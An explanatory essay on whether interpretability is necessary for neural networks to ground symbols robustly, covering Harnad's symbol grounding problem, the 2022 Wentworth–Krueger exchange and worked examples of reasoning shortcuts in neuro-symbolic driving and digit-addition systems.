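# Is Interpretability Necessary for Robust Symbol Grounding in Neural Networks?

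## The claim and its background

Symbol grounding is the connection between a symbol and the thing it stands for. In some AI systems, a neural network has to supply that connection. For example, a driving system might have the written rule "if there is a pedestrian ahead, stop", with a network trained on camera images determining when the symbol "pedestrian" applies. An engineer can read the rule and agree with it, but if the network applies the symbol to anything upright near the kerb, or to people only in daylight, the car may still hit someone even though the rule is correct. This raises the question of what would justify trusting the network to apply the symbol correctly.

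John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, claimed in 2022 that a neural network's symbols will not reliably mean what their names suggest unless someone interprets the network, that is, works out what its internal states stand for. David Krueger, a machine-learning researcher, replied that there may be other ways to become equally confident in what the symbols mean. They disagreed in a handful of forum comments. Their disagreement draws on a much older problem in cognitive science, also called symbol grounding, which is easy to confuse with it.

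### Networks, symbols and systems that combine them

A neural network is a mathematical function built from layers of simple units, with a very large number of adjustable numbers called weights. Each unit multiplies its inputs by its weights, adds the products, applies a fixed nonlinear function to the sum, and passes the result to the next layer. If the inputs are the pixel values of a camera image, the output might be a number between 0 and 1 that engineers read as the probability that a pedestrian is present. A training procedure sets the weights automatically. It compares the network's output with the desired output on many examples and adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. The resulting function does well on the training examples, but its weights are unlabeled.

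A symbol is a discrete token that a system reasons with and that its designers intend to stand for something in the world. A neuro-symbolic system combines a neural network with symbols. The network, called the concept extractor, maps inputs to symbols, and a set of logical rules, called the background knowledge, links the symbols to the final answer. If *x* is the camera image, the concept extractor *f* produces the symbols *c* = *f*(*x*), and the rules determine from *c* whether the car stops or goes.

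*Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (2026), an introduction to the topic in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research*, credits the use of concepts in neural networks with better generalisation and with decisions that are easier to interpret. But the second benefit depends on the concepts being named accurately. A log that reads "pedestrian, therefore stop" explains the car's behaviour only if a pedestrian activated the "pedestrian" concept.

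Grounding is correct when the symbol stands for what the designers intended, and robust when it stays correct on inputs and tasks unlike those in training, such as scenes at night, in snow, or with a person on crutches. Driving well on familiar roads doesn't show that a system has either property, since a network that mixed up pedestrians and red lights would stop for both.

### Harnad's symbol grounding problem

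The phrase "symbol grounding problem" comes from the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad, who was writing about minds. In the 1980s, many of his colleagues held that thinking simply is the manipulation of symbols. In *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, Harnad (1990) spelled out what that would involve. A symbol system consists of arbitrary physical tokens, such as marks on paper or states of a computer, which are combined into strings according to explicit rules that are themselves made of tokens. The rules operate only on the tokens' shapes, never on their meanings, yet an observer can systematically interpret the whole system as being about something.

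Harnad asks the reader to imagine learning Chinese as a first language from nothing but a Chinese/Chinese dictionary. Each entry leads only to more characters and more entries, so the learner never finds out what any character means. Someone who already speaks another language might work out the meanings, as cryptologists do with ancient scripts, but only by drawing on that first language and their experience of the world. A purely symbolic model of the mind has no first language to draw on. Its symbols mean something to the people who read them, as words in a book do, and Harnad asks how they could mean anything to the system itself.

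His proposed solution works from the senses upwards, in three stages:

- The system forms "iconic representations", analogue copies of the patterns that objects cast on its sensors. These are enough to tell two inputs apart and to judge how alike they are.
- It reduces those copies to "categorical representations", which keep only the features that reliably separate members of a category from the things one might confuse with them. A name such as "horse" can then attach to the category.
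- It combines names into descriptions. Given grounded symbols for "horse" and "stripes", the string "horse & stripes" grounds "zebra", and a system that had never met a zebra could in principle recognise one at first sight.

Harnad suggested that neural networks could find the distinguishing features in the second stage by adjusting their weights in response to feedback about names. He called them "one natural candidate" and allowed that there might be others. Three years later, *Symbol Grounding is an Empirical Problem* (Harnad, 1993) described the network in his model as a placeholder for any mechanism that can learn the right features from sensory input. If networks failed, another learning mechanism might still succeed. Which mechanism can sort and name things as people do is a matter for experiment. Harnad also denied that grounding is the same as meaning, or that anyone could prove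 it necessary or sufficient for meaning. He gave reasons for betting that a robot whose verbal and physical abilities nobody could tell from a human's would have a mind, but he accepted that it might not.

Wentworth and Krueger are instead debating whether a system's symbols mean what its designers intended, and how anyone could tell. Harnad set aside a very similar question. Two of his critics had taken the grounding problem to be that an outsider can always reinterpret a system's symbols. Harnad answered that the problem would remain even if a system provably had only one possible interpretation, because that interpretation would still come from outside. Another critic was content for outside observers to assign the meanings. Harnad replied that this was a reasonable goal for building useful machines, but not for modelling thought. In a footnote to the earlier paper, he had said that grounding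 is strictly speaking a problem for cognitive modelling and not for AI in general, although he thought grounded symbols might improve performance, especially in robotics and machine vision.

The designer of a driving system wants a useful machine, and whether a symbol is useful is a separate question from whether it means anything to the machine. An electronic dictionary can have every entry right and serve its users perfectly, even though its symbols mean nothing to the machine. A robot could also have a symbol that its sensors and behaviour tie firmly to upright objects near kerbs. That symbol may be grounded in Harnad's sense, but it isn't the one the designers wanted when they named it "pedestrian".

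Harnad illustrates error with a world of edible and poisonous mushrooms that look much alike. A forager eats some, gets sick from some, and gradually learns features that tell the two kinds apart. In new territory these features may turn out to be "false friends", and the network has to revise them. Harnad sees no deep difficulty in this, because being wrong just means eating the wrong thing, and what the mushrooms "really" are is not at issue. That seems fair for a theory of how people manage to categorise. But an engineer building a self-driving car needs to rule out beforehand features that work in one city and fail in the next, because people could be hit while the car learns from its mistakes.

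Harnad's two tests for whether an interpretation is deserved are relevant to the later dispute because neither requires finding out what a particular unit inside the network stands for. The first is whether the system meets the formal definition of a symbol system. The second, a test of behaviour, is whether it can discriminate, identify and describe the things its symbols refer to. But he meant behaviour on the full human scale, and he repeatedly warned against reading much into the success of small systems on toy tasks. Present-day concept extractors with a fixed list of symbols are far from passing the behavioural test.

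### The exchange of 2022

The disputed claim came up in an argument about research priorities. In *Cars and Elephants*, posted on the forum LessWrong on 31 October 2022, Krueger (2022) questioned AI safety researchers' enthusiasm for mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to reverse engineer the computations inside a trained network. He first separated two assumptions about AI systems with roughly human-level general ability. "Weak tractability" is the assumption that people could fully understand how such systems work, given the right instructions and tools. "Strong tractability" is the assumption that people can build such systems to be interpretable without losing too much performance relative to rival systems.

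Krueger claimed that if strong tractability is true, then mechanistic interpretability is probably not the best way to engineer competitive systems of this kind. Suppose you want a safe car, and you have a broken-down car and a healthy elephant. You could replace the car's bad parts, or you could study the elephant and tinker with it until it behaved safely and predictably. The elephant represents the trained network, which works although nobody understands it. The car represents the neuro-symbolic approach that Krueger associates with the computer scientist Stuart Russell, built on modular design, probabilistic programming and formal methods.

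The argument behind the analogy is that if interpretable systems can be competitive, simple principles must underlie intelligent behaviour. Earlier AI research has already suggested what some of these principles might be, so there is little reason to expect that recognising and extracting them from a trained network would be easier than building them in deliberately. If there are no such principles, interpretability research shouldn't be expected to produce safe, competitive systems either.

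Krueger called his argument hand-wavy and said he had spent about an hour writing it up. He accepted that interpretability had a place in a portfolio of approaches, for instance as an extra way to detect danger. He thought that even weak tractability was probably false, and that this might explain more of his scepticism than the analogy did. He also said he had not tried to answer counter-arguments, such as the one that the neuro-symbolic methods "aren't actually more interpretable".

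Wentworth raised that objection the same day, having already made the case for it in an earlier post, *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc* (2022). The post considers a small causal diagram in which the season influences both rain and the use of a sprinkler, either of which makes the pavement wet and therefore slippery. The diagram looks transparent because of its labels, but the mathematics doesn't use them. If "rain" and "sprinkler" are replaced with random strings, the model computes exactly what it did before, but the reader no longer knows what it is about. Wentworth grants that connecting labels to real objects isn't the job of a causal model, but argues that it is the whole purpose of interpretability. A successful result would be something like finding a neuron that responds robustly and specifically to trees, so that we know what it corresponds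 to in the world. Checking what a node labelled "tree" corresponds to is no easier than checking an unlabelled neuron.

I think the point about labels still holds, but a commenter under the post noted a limit to it. If one model solves a problem with 5 unlabelled parameters and another needs 5,000, it is reasonable to call the first more interpretable. Smaller size also favours neuro-symbolic systems to some extent, because verifying the groundings of a driving system's dozen symbols is a much smaller task than explaining every unit in its network. Naming the symbols does not verify any of those groundings.

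Applied to Krueger's analogy, the argument implies that there is no broken car. Wentworth first compared symbolic methods to two toddlers in a car costume making engine noises, then edited in a comparison he preferred, the car from the cartoon *The Flintstones*, which moves because the passengers run with their legs beneath it. The legs most naturally stand for the human readers, who supply the meanings that the system appears to have. Wentworth added that nobody has yet built anything like a car or knows the mechanics and chemistry that an engine requires. People study the elephant mainly to learn those principles, and only secondarily to make the elephant safe.

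Krueger replied twice. In the first reply, he said that if we lack the basic principles, interpretability becomes much harder too, because we would somehow have to learn them from its tools. He understood the field's main stated purpose to be catching models that do bad things, such as deceiving people, rather than teaching us those principles. Developers could then decline to deploy such models, build systems differently, or train the behaviour away. In the second reply, he called the argument about labels only tangentially related to his post, because much interpretability work studies how a network uses concepts within a larger algorithm, which the argument doesn't address. He added that one reason to use neuro-symbolic methods is to impose a good high-level structure, such as modularity, from the start.

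Wentworth made the claim about grounding in his answer to this. For the symbols in the reasoning part to robustly mean what we intend, he wrote, we need to connect them to the right structures inside the network. We can't just train a network to emit certain symbols for certain inputs and then treat those symbols as if they had the intended meaning. He was happy with the general plan of using networks to ground symbols and building interpretable logic on top, but he called interpretability "a necessary step" in that plan if the symbols are to be robustly and correctly grounded. In his view, modularity doesn't remove the need for interpretability, because modules pass symbols to one another, and a tidy arrangement of modules is of limited use if nobody knows what those symbols mean.

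In his last comment in the exchange, Krueger complained that the meaning of "interpretability" seemed to be shifting. He considered three readings of the claim and thought none was both true and informative. He thought the substantive disagreement might be over whether people could reach high levels of justified confidence, meaning belief on adequate evidence that the symbols are grounded as intended, by means that look very different from interpretability. He believed they could, and suggested a principled understanding of how to train systems to ground symbols the way we want, empirical work, or either or both of these combined with mechanistic interpretability. It wasn't clear to him that any of this would give us as much confidence as we would like, which he thought was a good argument for pursuing governance as well. He also doubted that grounding was a good way to frame the issue, because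 there may be no clear boundary between symbols and everything else in a system, and he saw no reason to assume that reverse engineering would do better here than engineering.

Wentworth and Krueger were thinking aloud, and neither offered a proof. Where Wentworth needs a reason why training alone can't ground the symbols, his comment has a placeholder in angle brackets, which refers to "all the usual reasons" why maximising a training objective fails to give people what they intended. Many readers of that forum would have known roughly which reasons he meant and found them convincing. But reasons to expect that training will often go wrong don't establish that it must, or that looking inside the network is the only remedy. Krueger's argument is no more complete, since he lists kinds of evidence that might be enough but gives no case in which one of them has been. By the end they were also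 discussing slightly different questions, since Wentworth's sentence is about what it takes for symbols to be grounded, and most of Krueger's answer is about what it takes to be confident that they are.

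## What "interpretability" and "necessary" mean in the claim

In his last reply to Wentworth, Krueger went through three possible meanings of "interpretability" in the claim that it is a necessary step towards grounding symbols robustly and correctly.

- It might mean mechanistic interpretability as researchers currently practise it. He thought the claim was then false.
- It might mean understanding the grounding well enough to have justified confidence that it works as expected. He thought the claim was false here too, because a network could ground its symbols well without anyone having justified confidence that it did, although he added that having the confidence is much better.
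- It might simply mean good grounding, in which case the claim is a tautology.

The rebuttal about confidence is correct that whether a symbol stands for pedestrians depends on the network and the world, not on what the engineers know. But engineers deciding whether to let a car onto the road can't act on a fact they have no reason to believe. They need to know whether anyone could be justified in trusting the symbol without interpretability, which the rebuttal doesn't address.

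If we keep Krueger's definition and ask about confidence instead, the claim is true by definition. If interpretability means understanding the grounding well enough for justified confidence, nobody can have justified confidence without it. The claim is worth disputing only if "interpretability" names a particular way of becoming confident, which leaves open whether there are others.

### Four readings

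The claim therefore has two adjustable parts: what interpretability is necessary for, and what counts as interpretability. Four combinations matter.

- Reading 1: Without inspection of internals, symbols cannot be correctly grounded.
- Reading 2: Without mechanistic interpretability, nobody can have justified confidence that they are.
- Reading 3: Without some knowledge of what the internal states stand for, nobody can have justified confidence.
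- Reading 4: For large present-day networks and high standards of confidence, no method without inspection suffices in practice.

"Inspection" here means examining the weights and activations inside the network that produces the symbols. Recording the symbols doesn't count, since any test of the network has to record them.

Wentworth's wording is closest to Reading 1. He told Krueger that symbols will robustly mean what we intend only if we "pick the right neural structures" to connect them to, which sounds like a condition on grounding itself. But a person does the picking, and his complaint about modularity was that people wouldn't know what the symbols mean. Both points support Reading 3. His only argument is about how training objectives tend to work out, so it fits a claim about practice, such as Reading 4, better than a claim about what is possible.

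Reading 2 has the least support in Wentworth's words. He partly agreed with Krueger that much interpretability research is about something else, and said that a lot of it doesn't focus on what he considers the hard part, assigning external meaning to internal structures. He is therefore very unlikely to have meant that the field's existing methods were the necessary step. Krueger's topic from the start was mechanistic interpretability, and in a follow-up post, *Mechanistic Interpretability as Reverse Engineering (follow-up to “cars and elephants”)*, he equated it with reverse engineering and contrasted it with engineering. Krueger rejects Reading 2 and seems to reject Reading 3 as well, since he expects high levels of justified confidence from methods unlike any sensible notion of interpretability. He is closer to Reading 4, because he doubts that his alternatives will deliver as much confidence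 as we would like.

Reading 2 also depends on what "mechanistic" covers. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, found four uses of the term. Two are cultural and refer either to work by a particular research community or, more loosely, to all interpretability research. The other two are technical. In the narrow sense, a mechanistic study identifies causal mechanisms that explain, in terms of a network's intermediate representations, how it gets from input to output. In the broad sense, any description of a model's weights or activations qualifies. Some researchers want a stricter definition that requires a complete causal path from input to output. Saphra and Wiegreffe point out that this would exclude most of the field's early work. Combined with Reading 2, it would also mean that hardly anyone today has justified confidence in the symbols of any sizeable network.

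In a similar disagreement under Krueger's post, Ryan Greenblatt, who worked on model internals at Redwood Research, objected that the post treated mechanistic interpretability as if it had to explain everything. He argued that we can get some evidence about whether a language model is lying without knowing how it chooses between "is" and "was". Krueger replied that we probably do need to understand such things to tell whether a model is lying. If Krueger is right, checking a single symbol could require understanding much of the network. Reading 2 requires far less work, and is therefore more plausible, if Greenblatt is right.

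### Three test cases

Suppose a developer trains a pedestrian detector on a poor collection of images. Because the random starting weights happen to be lucky, training produces a function that reports pedestrians and nothing else, even at night, in snow, or when the person is on crutches. The detector's "pedestrian" symbol is correctly and robustly grounded although nobody has looked inside the network, so Reading 1 is false.

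Wentworth could fairly answer that he was describing a plan, and a plan shouldn't rely on luck. His claim would then be that every dependable procedure for producing correctly grounded symbols includes inspection. The lucky network doesn't contradict this, but a training method that dependably produced the right symbols without inspection would, even if nobody yet knew it was dependable. (Reliabilists, who hold that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it, might also count trust in such a method as justified.) The lucky network doesn't refute Readings 2, 3 and 4 either, because nobody has any reason to trust it.

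Suppose a builder proves that any network of a certain kind must apply every symbol as intended if it makes no mistakes on a particular training set and certain assumptions about the data are true. She trains such a network and confirms that it makes no mistakes on that set, but never examines its weights or activations. If she has good grounds for the assumptions, her confidence in the network is justified even though she hasn't reverse engineered it. So Reading 2 is false as a claim about what is possible.

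This case is consistent with Reading 3 only if the reading is close to trivial. The builder knows what one internal state of the driving system stands for, because her proof concludes that the state carrying the symbol "pedestrian" stands for pedestrians. If that knowledge is enough, Reading 3 amounts to little more than the claim that nobody can be sure a symbol means "pedestrian" without knowing what it means. We could also require knowledge of states other than the symbols, but then the case would refute Reading 3, because the builder has no such knowledge. The case doesn't affect Reading 4, since an imaginary theorem isn't evidence about whether a real one would apply to large present-day networks.

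The third case is much closer to ordinary practice. A designer builds a layer of units labelled "pedestrian", "red light" and so on, runs several thousand annotated images through the network, and counts how often each unit agrees with the annotations. She does nothing else. Does this count as interpretability?

That depends partly on where we draw the boundary of the system. In the car as a whole, the concept layer sits between the camera and the decision, so reading it means looking at an internal state. If we consider only the concept extractor, that layer is the output, and the same measurement is a test of behaviour. Saphra and Wiegreffe's narrow technical sense excludes the comparison either way, because it rules out both input-output tests and mere correlations between activations and inputs. Their broad sense would admit it if the whole car is the model. Practice doesn't give a clear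 answer either. The designer's method is similar to probing, in which researchers train a small classifier to read a property off a network's activations. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), a survey of the field, reports that researchers now often classify probing as mechanistic, although it is older than the mechanistic movement.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, draw a firmer line. In their definition, a mechanistic explanation has to be falsifiable, concern the model itself and not the software around it, refer to real entities and not convenient fictions, and trace a causal process step by step. They contrast this with concept-based interpretability, which is where the designer's comparison belongs. They also adopt three criteria for saying that a pattern of activations represents a property:

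- The activations carry information about the property, so that a probe could recover it.
- The model uses this information, so that removing it makes the model worse at its task.
- The activations can misrepresent the property. If researchers copy in activations from an input that has the property, the model becomes more likely to treat the new input as having it too.

The designer has checked only the first criterion. The architecture comes close to guaranteeing the other two, because the rules determine what the car does from the symbols alone. If she overwrites the symbol with "pedestrian" on an empty road, the car will stop. This is an advantage of neuro-symbolic systems. But the criteria don't determine which of two closely correlated properties a symbol represents. If nearly every upright object near a kerb in her images is a pedestrian, a symbol for upright objects near kerbs will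 pass all three tests for "pedestrian".

The designer's comparison seems to count as interpretability in the broad sense, since it gives an account of what some internal states stand for, but not as inspection or mechanistic interpretability. Krueger could call the same activity empirical work. He and Wentworth might then agree about everything the designer did and disagree only about what to call it. The question of how much confidence her comparison justifies would remain.

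### Whether the labels do any work

Wentworth's definition is about as broad as this. In *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc*, he wrote that connecting a model's internal symbols and quantities to external things is "exactly what interpretability is all about". He pointed out that his diagram of season, rain and sprinkler, without its names, could equally describe how the season affects his bedroom temperature and exercise, how these affect his sleep, and how his sleep affects his work the next day.

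Removing the names is an old test in AI. *Truly Part of You* traces it to Drew McDermott's paper "Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity", which criticised programs that supposedly represented facts such as "happiness is a state of mind" by linking two named nodes. McDermott wanted to stop researchers from overrating their own programs, so he advised them to replace the names with meaningless machine-generated ones, such as G1073, and see whether they still admired the result. Wentworth uses the same test to argue that causal models and neural networks are equally hard to interpret.

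We can read his definition in several ways, and each changes the claim about grounding. If interpretability is the connection between symbol and thing, then it is grounding, and the claim is Krueger's tautology. If it is someone's knowledge of the connection, however obtained, the claim is Reading 3, which the builder's proof has already shown to be close to trivial. The claim rules something out only if interpretability means learning about the connection by examining the network, and then it needs an argument that no other source of knowledge is enough.

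The discussion under Wentworth's post shows how easy it is to adopt the first sense without noticing. One participant described a hand-written tree detector that looks for green pixels. Anyone can predict that it will fail in autumn, so the participant called it interpretable but not robust. Someone replied that it isn't interpretable, because interpreting it as a tree detector is wrong. On that usage, a symbol is interpretable only if it already stands for what it is labeled as, and interpretability is necessary for correct grounding by definition. It seems more natural to say that someone who notices the dependence on green has interpreted the detector successfully and discovered that its label is wrong. We want to be able to use interpretability to find bad grounding as well as good.

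A definition can also be so broad that it excludes nothing. *Foundations of Interpretable Models* (2025) calls a function interpretable for a user if the user can translate its inputs into familiar terms and always arrive at a translation of the function's output. Every function is interpretable in principle by this standard, so requiring a network to be interpretable would not rule any out. Interpretability is hard to check, however, because agreement on training examples doesn't guarantee agreement on other inputs. Testing every input is impractical even for black-and-white images of 10 by 10 pixels, since there are 2¹⁰⁰ of them, or about 10³⁰.

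There are two good objections to the conclusion Wentworth drew from removing the labels. One is that hand-built models usually have far fewer unlabelled parts. The commenter who raised this under the post thought the difference would matter little at scale, because if one approach needs a trillion unlabelled parts and the other a quadrillion, people will understand neither. They also suggested a more modest title for the post, saying roughly that logical and probabilistic systems can be inscrutable messes too.

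The other objection is that the designers of a hand-built model decide how its variables connect to its inputs. "Season" may come from a calendar and "sprinkler" from a sensor on the valve. If someone deletes the word "sprinkler", an engineer can still follow the wire to the valve. Wentworth answered objections of this kind by arguing that variables in large human-written programs also drift away from what they supposedly represent, and that many ordinary bugs are cases of this. That is true, but a programmer who finds such a bug knows what the variable was connected to and can check the connection. The objection therefore succeeds against the claim that the two kinds of model are equally hard to interpret. It is much weaker for a camera-based driving system, because no sensor on the road outputs "pedestrian". The designers can only supply annotated images and hope that the network learns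 the distinction they had in mind.

### The name transfer game

In *Interpretability Is in the Mind of the Beholder*, Marconato, Passerini and Teso (2023) build on the exercise of removing labels and recovering their meanings to define interpretability as a machine's ability to communicate with a particular person. Factors in the world, such as an object's colour and shape, cause an image. The person describes the image using her own named concepts, and the machine computes its own variables from it. Communication is possible if the person's names can be applied to the machine's variables without changing their meaning.

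Suppose she has a knob for each factor in the scene and a display for each of the machine's variables. She turns the colour knob. If one display changes in a way she can follow, and turning the other knobs doesn't change it, she can label it "colour". In practice, researchers collect or construct annotated images, feed them to the concept extractor, and look for matches between annotations and variables. The designer in the third case did nearly the same thing, but started with labels already attached.

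Marconato and colleagues call a representation "aligned" if names can transfer in this way. In the simplest version, where the factors can vary independently, each machine variable that is supposed to be interpretable must have the form

M_j = μ_j(G_π(j), N_j)

Here G_π(j) is the factor matched to the variable M_j, N_j is independent noise, and μ_j is the function that turns the factor into the variable. There are two conditions:

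- As long as the matched factor stays fixed, changing any other factor leaves the variable unchanged. If no pedestrian is present, then moving a bin to the kerb or switching from day to night must not affect "pedestrian".
- Averaged over the noise, the variable only rises or only falls as its factor increases. This excludes scrambled codes. A variable might depend on nothing except the distance to a pedestrian, yet assign an arbitrary number to each distance, and then nobody could read it.

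The first condition is equivalent to disentanglement, which researchers have often linked to interpretability. A scrambled code can satisfy this condition, so the paper concludes that disentanglement is not enough.

Correct grounding requires a variable to be both aligned with a factor and correctly labeled. A unit labeled "pedestrian" that responded exactly to red lights would be perfectly aligned with red lights but have the wrong label. The game would expose the mistake, because the player names a display by what moves it.

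Alignment alone may also be insufficient when factors influence one another. Heating a piece of metal changes its colour, and a person who understands "temperature" expects this. Marconato and colleagues describe a machine whose temperature and colour variables both track the world correctly but are not linked internally. If someone overwrites the temperature variable, the colour variable does not change, though the person would expect it to. In a neuro-symbolic system, such links can be written explicitly into the background knowledge, so a reader can check them without inspecting the network.

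This definition matters for Wentworth's claim mainly because it makes interpretation depend on grounding, whereas the claim makes grounding depend on interpretation. A representation can be aligned even if no one plays the game, so correct grounding can exist without interpretation, as with the lucky network. But communication requires at least rough alignment, so interpretation requires grounding. *Actionable Interpretability Must Be Defined in Terms of Symmetries* (Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) makes the same dependence explicit. It holds that to interpret a model, a user must be able to predict its outputs, its variables must mean what the user means by them, so that "red" in the model matches "red" for the person, and the model must be of a kind the user can reason about. A nonlinear model could therefore have every variable correctly grounded and still not be interpretable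 to someone who can only reason about linear relationships.

Playing the game is a way to find out whether the symbols are aligned. The player reads the machine's variables, but not its weights or the computations that produce those variables. If playing can justify confidence that the symbols are aligned, it counts against Reading 2, and against Reading 4 too if it works for large networks. The scope of that confidence depends on which knobs the player has turned.

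Marconato and colleagues illustrate the risk with images of simple white shapes on a black background. Developers train a concept extractor on images fully annotated for shape and size, with every object in the centre. They then freeze the extractor and use a second model to predict, from the shape and size variables alone, whether an object is closer to the top-right or the bottom-left corner. Neither variable should contain information about position, yet the second model can do better than chance, a problem known as concept leakage. Checking the variables against the original annotations wouldn't reveal the leakage, because the position of the objects never varies in those images.

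The paper proves that perfectly aligned representations have no leakage, but a player would notice the failure here only if she thought to turn the position knob. This somewhat supports Wentworth's preference for looking inside, since someone who found position information entering the shape variable might detect the problem without first guessing which images to collect.

Most uses don't require perfect alignment. Marconato and colleagues note that people communicate well despite small differences in what they mean by their words, and that a system that explains whether apples are ripe may need "red" to be aligned but not "blue". They say the tolerable amount of misalignment depends on the application. Wentworth and Krueger don't specify an amount either, so the "high standards" in Reading 4 have no fixed value until someone specifies what the symbols are for and how serious a mistake would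 be.

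## Why correct answers do not show correct grounding

When Wentworth told Krueger that training alone wouldn't ground a network's symbols, he left a placeholder where his reason would go. Researchers have since worked out one such reason in detail for neuro-symbolic systems. Developers usually train these systems on their final answers, such as "stop" or "go", and many different meanings of the symbols lead to the same answers. A system can therefore learn what researchers call a reasoning shortcut, in which it answers accurately and obeys all its rules while its symbols stand for the wrong things.

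Training on answers alone is common because annotating symbols is expensive. Someone would have to label every image for each symbol on the designers' list, such as a pedestrian or a red light. Without these annotations, the symbols are latent variables, which the system infers and nobody observes directly.

A neural network can give correct answers even when its symbols don't mean what their names suggest. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* illustrates this with a program that adds two digits. In an ordinary logic program, a programmer would create ten symbols for the left digit and ten for the right, then write rules that use them accordingly, so each symbol would mean what its name suggests. A network that learns to supply the same symbols might use the first ten for the right digit and the others for the left, and every sum would still be correct.

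### What training on answers rewards

Let *x* be an image and let *g* be the true facts about it, for example that there is a pedestrian and no red light. The concept extractor *f* takes *x* and assigns a probability to each possible combination of symbols *c*. The inference layer β applies the background knowledge to *c* to compute the answer *y*. The background knowledge fixes β in advance, so training adjusts only *f*.

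The usual training objective is maximum likelihood, which means adjusting the weights until the system gives as much probability as possible to the correct answers in the training data. The probability of an answer is the total probability of all the combinations of symbols that lead to it:

p(y | x) = Σ p(c | x), summed over every c with β(c) = y

In one of the overview's examples, the extractor assigns a dashcam image independent probabilities of 0.9 for "red light" and 0.2 for "pedestrian". The rule is to stop for either. The car goes only if both are absent, which has a probability of 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08, so it stops with a probability of 0.92. Swapping the two numbers still gives 0.92, so both versions get the same training score on this image, whatever is actually in front of the car.

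A theorem makes this general. Write *f*\* for the extractor that grounds every symbol as intended. A system reaches maximum likelihood if and only if

β(f(x)) = β(f\*(x))

for essentially every image that the data could contain. This restricts *f* only through what β does with its output. If β leads from two different combinations of symbols to the same answer, we can take the images for which *f*\* produces the first combination, make *f* produce the second one instead, and lose nothing. The extractor is then not identifiable, since more than one version fits the data perfectly. Collecting more data of the same kind doesn't help, because the theorem already assumes an infinite supply.

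We can study these alternatives without the pixels by using a map α from the true facts to the symbols. For each *g*, α(*g*) is the average output of *f* over the images in which *g* is true. If all the symbols are correctly grounded, α(*g*) = *g*. A reasoning shortcut is any other α that still gives the right answers, so that β(α(*g*)) = β(*g*) for every *g* in the training data.

### From a car to an ambulance

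The rule "stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light" gives the same result if its two symbols are swapped. An extractor that labels pedestrians "red light" and red lights "pedestrian" therefore still makes the car stop whenever it should. It gets a perfect training score even if the training set includes every combination of pedestrians and red lights.

Marconato, Vergari and colleagues (2023), in *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal*, imagine someone reusing such an extractor in an autonomous ambulance, with an extra rule that permits it to ignore red lights in an emergency. This is what happens after the exchange:

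| What is ahead | Symbols that come on | Ordinary car | Ambulance in an emergency, correct symbols | Ambulance in an emergency, exchanged symbols |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | None | Go | Go | Go |
| Red light | "Pedestrian" | Stop | Go | Stop |
| Pedestrian | "Red light" | Stop | Stop | Go |
| Both | Both | Stop | Stop | Stop |

The ambulance waits at red lights it could safely cross, and drives at pedestrians. The new rule is sensible, and the extractor behaves exactly as it did in the car. The car's perfect record contained no information about which symbol stood for red lights and which for pedestrians.

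The exchange can be partial. In another version, "red light" activates for both pedestrians and red lights, and "pedestrian" never activates. The ordinary car still stops correctly, but the ambulance now also drives on when a red light and a pedestrian are both present.

If a car's network has swapped the symbols for "pedestrian" and "red light", the error matters even if nobody reuses the symbols in an ambulance. When the car stops for a pedestrian, its log gives a red light as the reason. The swap also affects formal verification, which engineers sometimes use to prove that a system has some property, such as always stopping when there is a pedestrian on the road. They could validly prove that the car stops whenever the "pedestrian" symbol is active, but the proof would be about red lights. A shortcut like this is harmless if people only want accurate answers that obey the rules on familiar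 roads, but it causes harm when they rely on the symbols themselves, by reading them, reasoning about them or using them with new rules. Neuro-symbolic systems attract designers largely because they seem to allow these uses.

### Two ways to read a digit

In the driving example, the ambiguity comes from the rule. It can also come from a shortage of data, as in a small version of a standard test called MNIST-Addition, in which a system sees two images of handwritten digits and has to give their sum. (MNIST is a widely used collection of such images.) Suppose that there are only two training examples, a 4 and a 5 with the answer 9, and a 2 and a 3 with the answer 5. The extractor reads each image separately. At least two groundings fit:

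| Image | Correct reading | Alternative reading |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 | 1 |
| 4 | 4 | 3 |
| 5 | 5 | 6 |

The alternative gives 4 + 1 = 5 and 3 + 6 = 9, so both answers are right. Six ordered pairs of digits add up to 5 and ten add up to 9, so 60 readings fit the data and 59 of them are wrong.

Adding the examples 5 + 5 = 10 and 3 + 5 = 8 would solve the problem here. The image of a 5 would then have to mean 5, which fixes the 4 and the 3, and the 3 fixes the 2. More examples would not solve the problem in the driving case, because the training set could already contain all four kinds of scene. Telling the two symbols apart would require something other than more scenes with the answers "stop" and "go".

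### Counting the shortcuts

Marconato and colleagues proved a theorem that gives the number of shortcuts for any task of this kind. In the overview's version of the theorem, it is

Σ 1{β(α(g)) = β(g) for every g in the training data} − 1

The sum runs over every map α that the extractor could learn. The term 1{...} equals 1 if the condition in the brackets is true and 0 otherwise, so the sum counts the maps that give perfect answers. We subtract 1 because one of those maps is the correct grounding. The theorem covers only deterministic maps, which always send a given true combination to the same combination of symbols.

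If the training data include every combination of facts and the extractor can learn any map, the maps that leave every answer unchanged are easy to count by hand. If *M* combinations lead to the same answer, each can be mapped to any of the *M* without changing that answer, which gives *M*^*M* possibilities. The total is the product of these numbers over all the answers.

The exclusive or (XOR) of two bits is 0 for (0,0) and (1,1), and 1 for (0,1) and (1,0). A map from bits to symbols gives perfect answers if it sends each pair to a pair with the same XOR. There are 2² × 2² = 16 such maps, and 15 of them are shortcuts. One swaps 0 and 1. Another sends (1,1) to (0,0) and (1,0) to (0,1) and leaves the other two pairs unchanged, so the first symbol is always 0 whatever the first bit is.

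The ordinary OR of two bits is 0 for (0,0) and 1 for the other three pairs. That gives 1¹ × 3³ = 27 maps, of which 26 are shortcuts. The driving rule is this OR with "stop" as 1, so a complete training set of stop and go labels allows 26 wrong ways to ground "pedestrian" and "red light".

Training on answers excludes 229 of the 4⁴ = 256 possible maps. In all 27 remaining maps, a clear road turns both symbols off, and anything that the car should stop for turns at least one of them on. The two symbols together therefore reliably mean "there is a reason to stop", but training does not determine how that meaning is divided between them.

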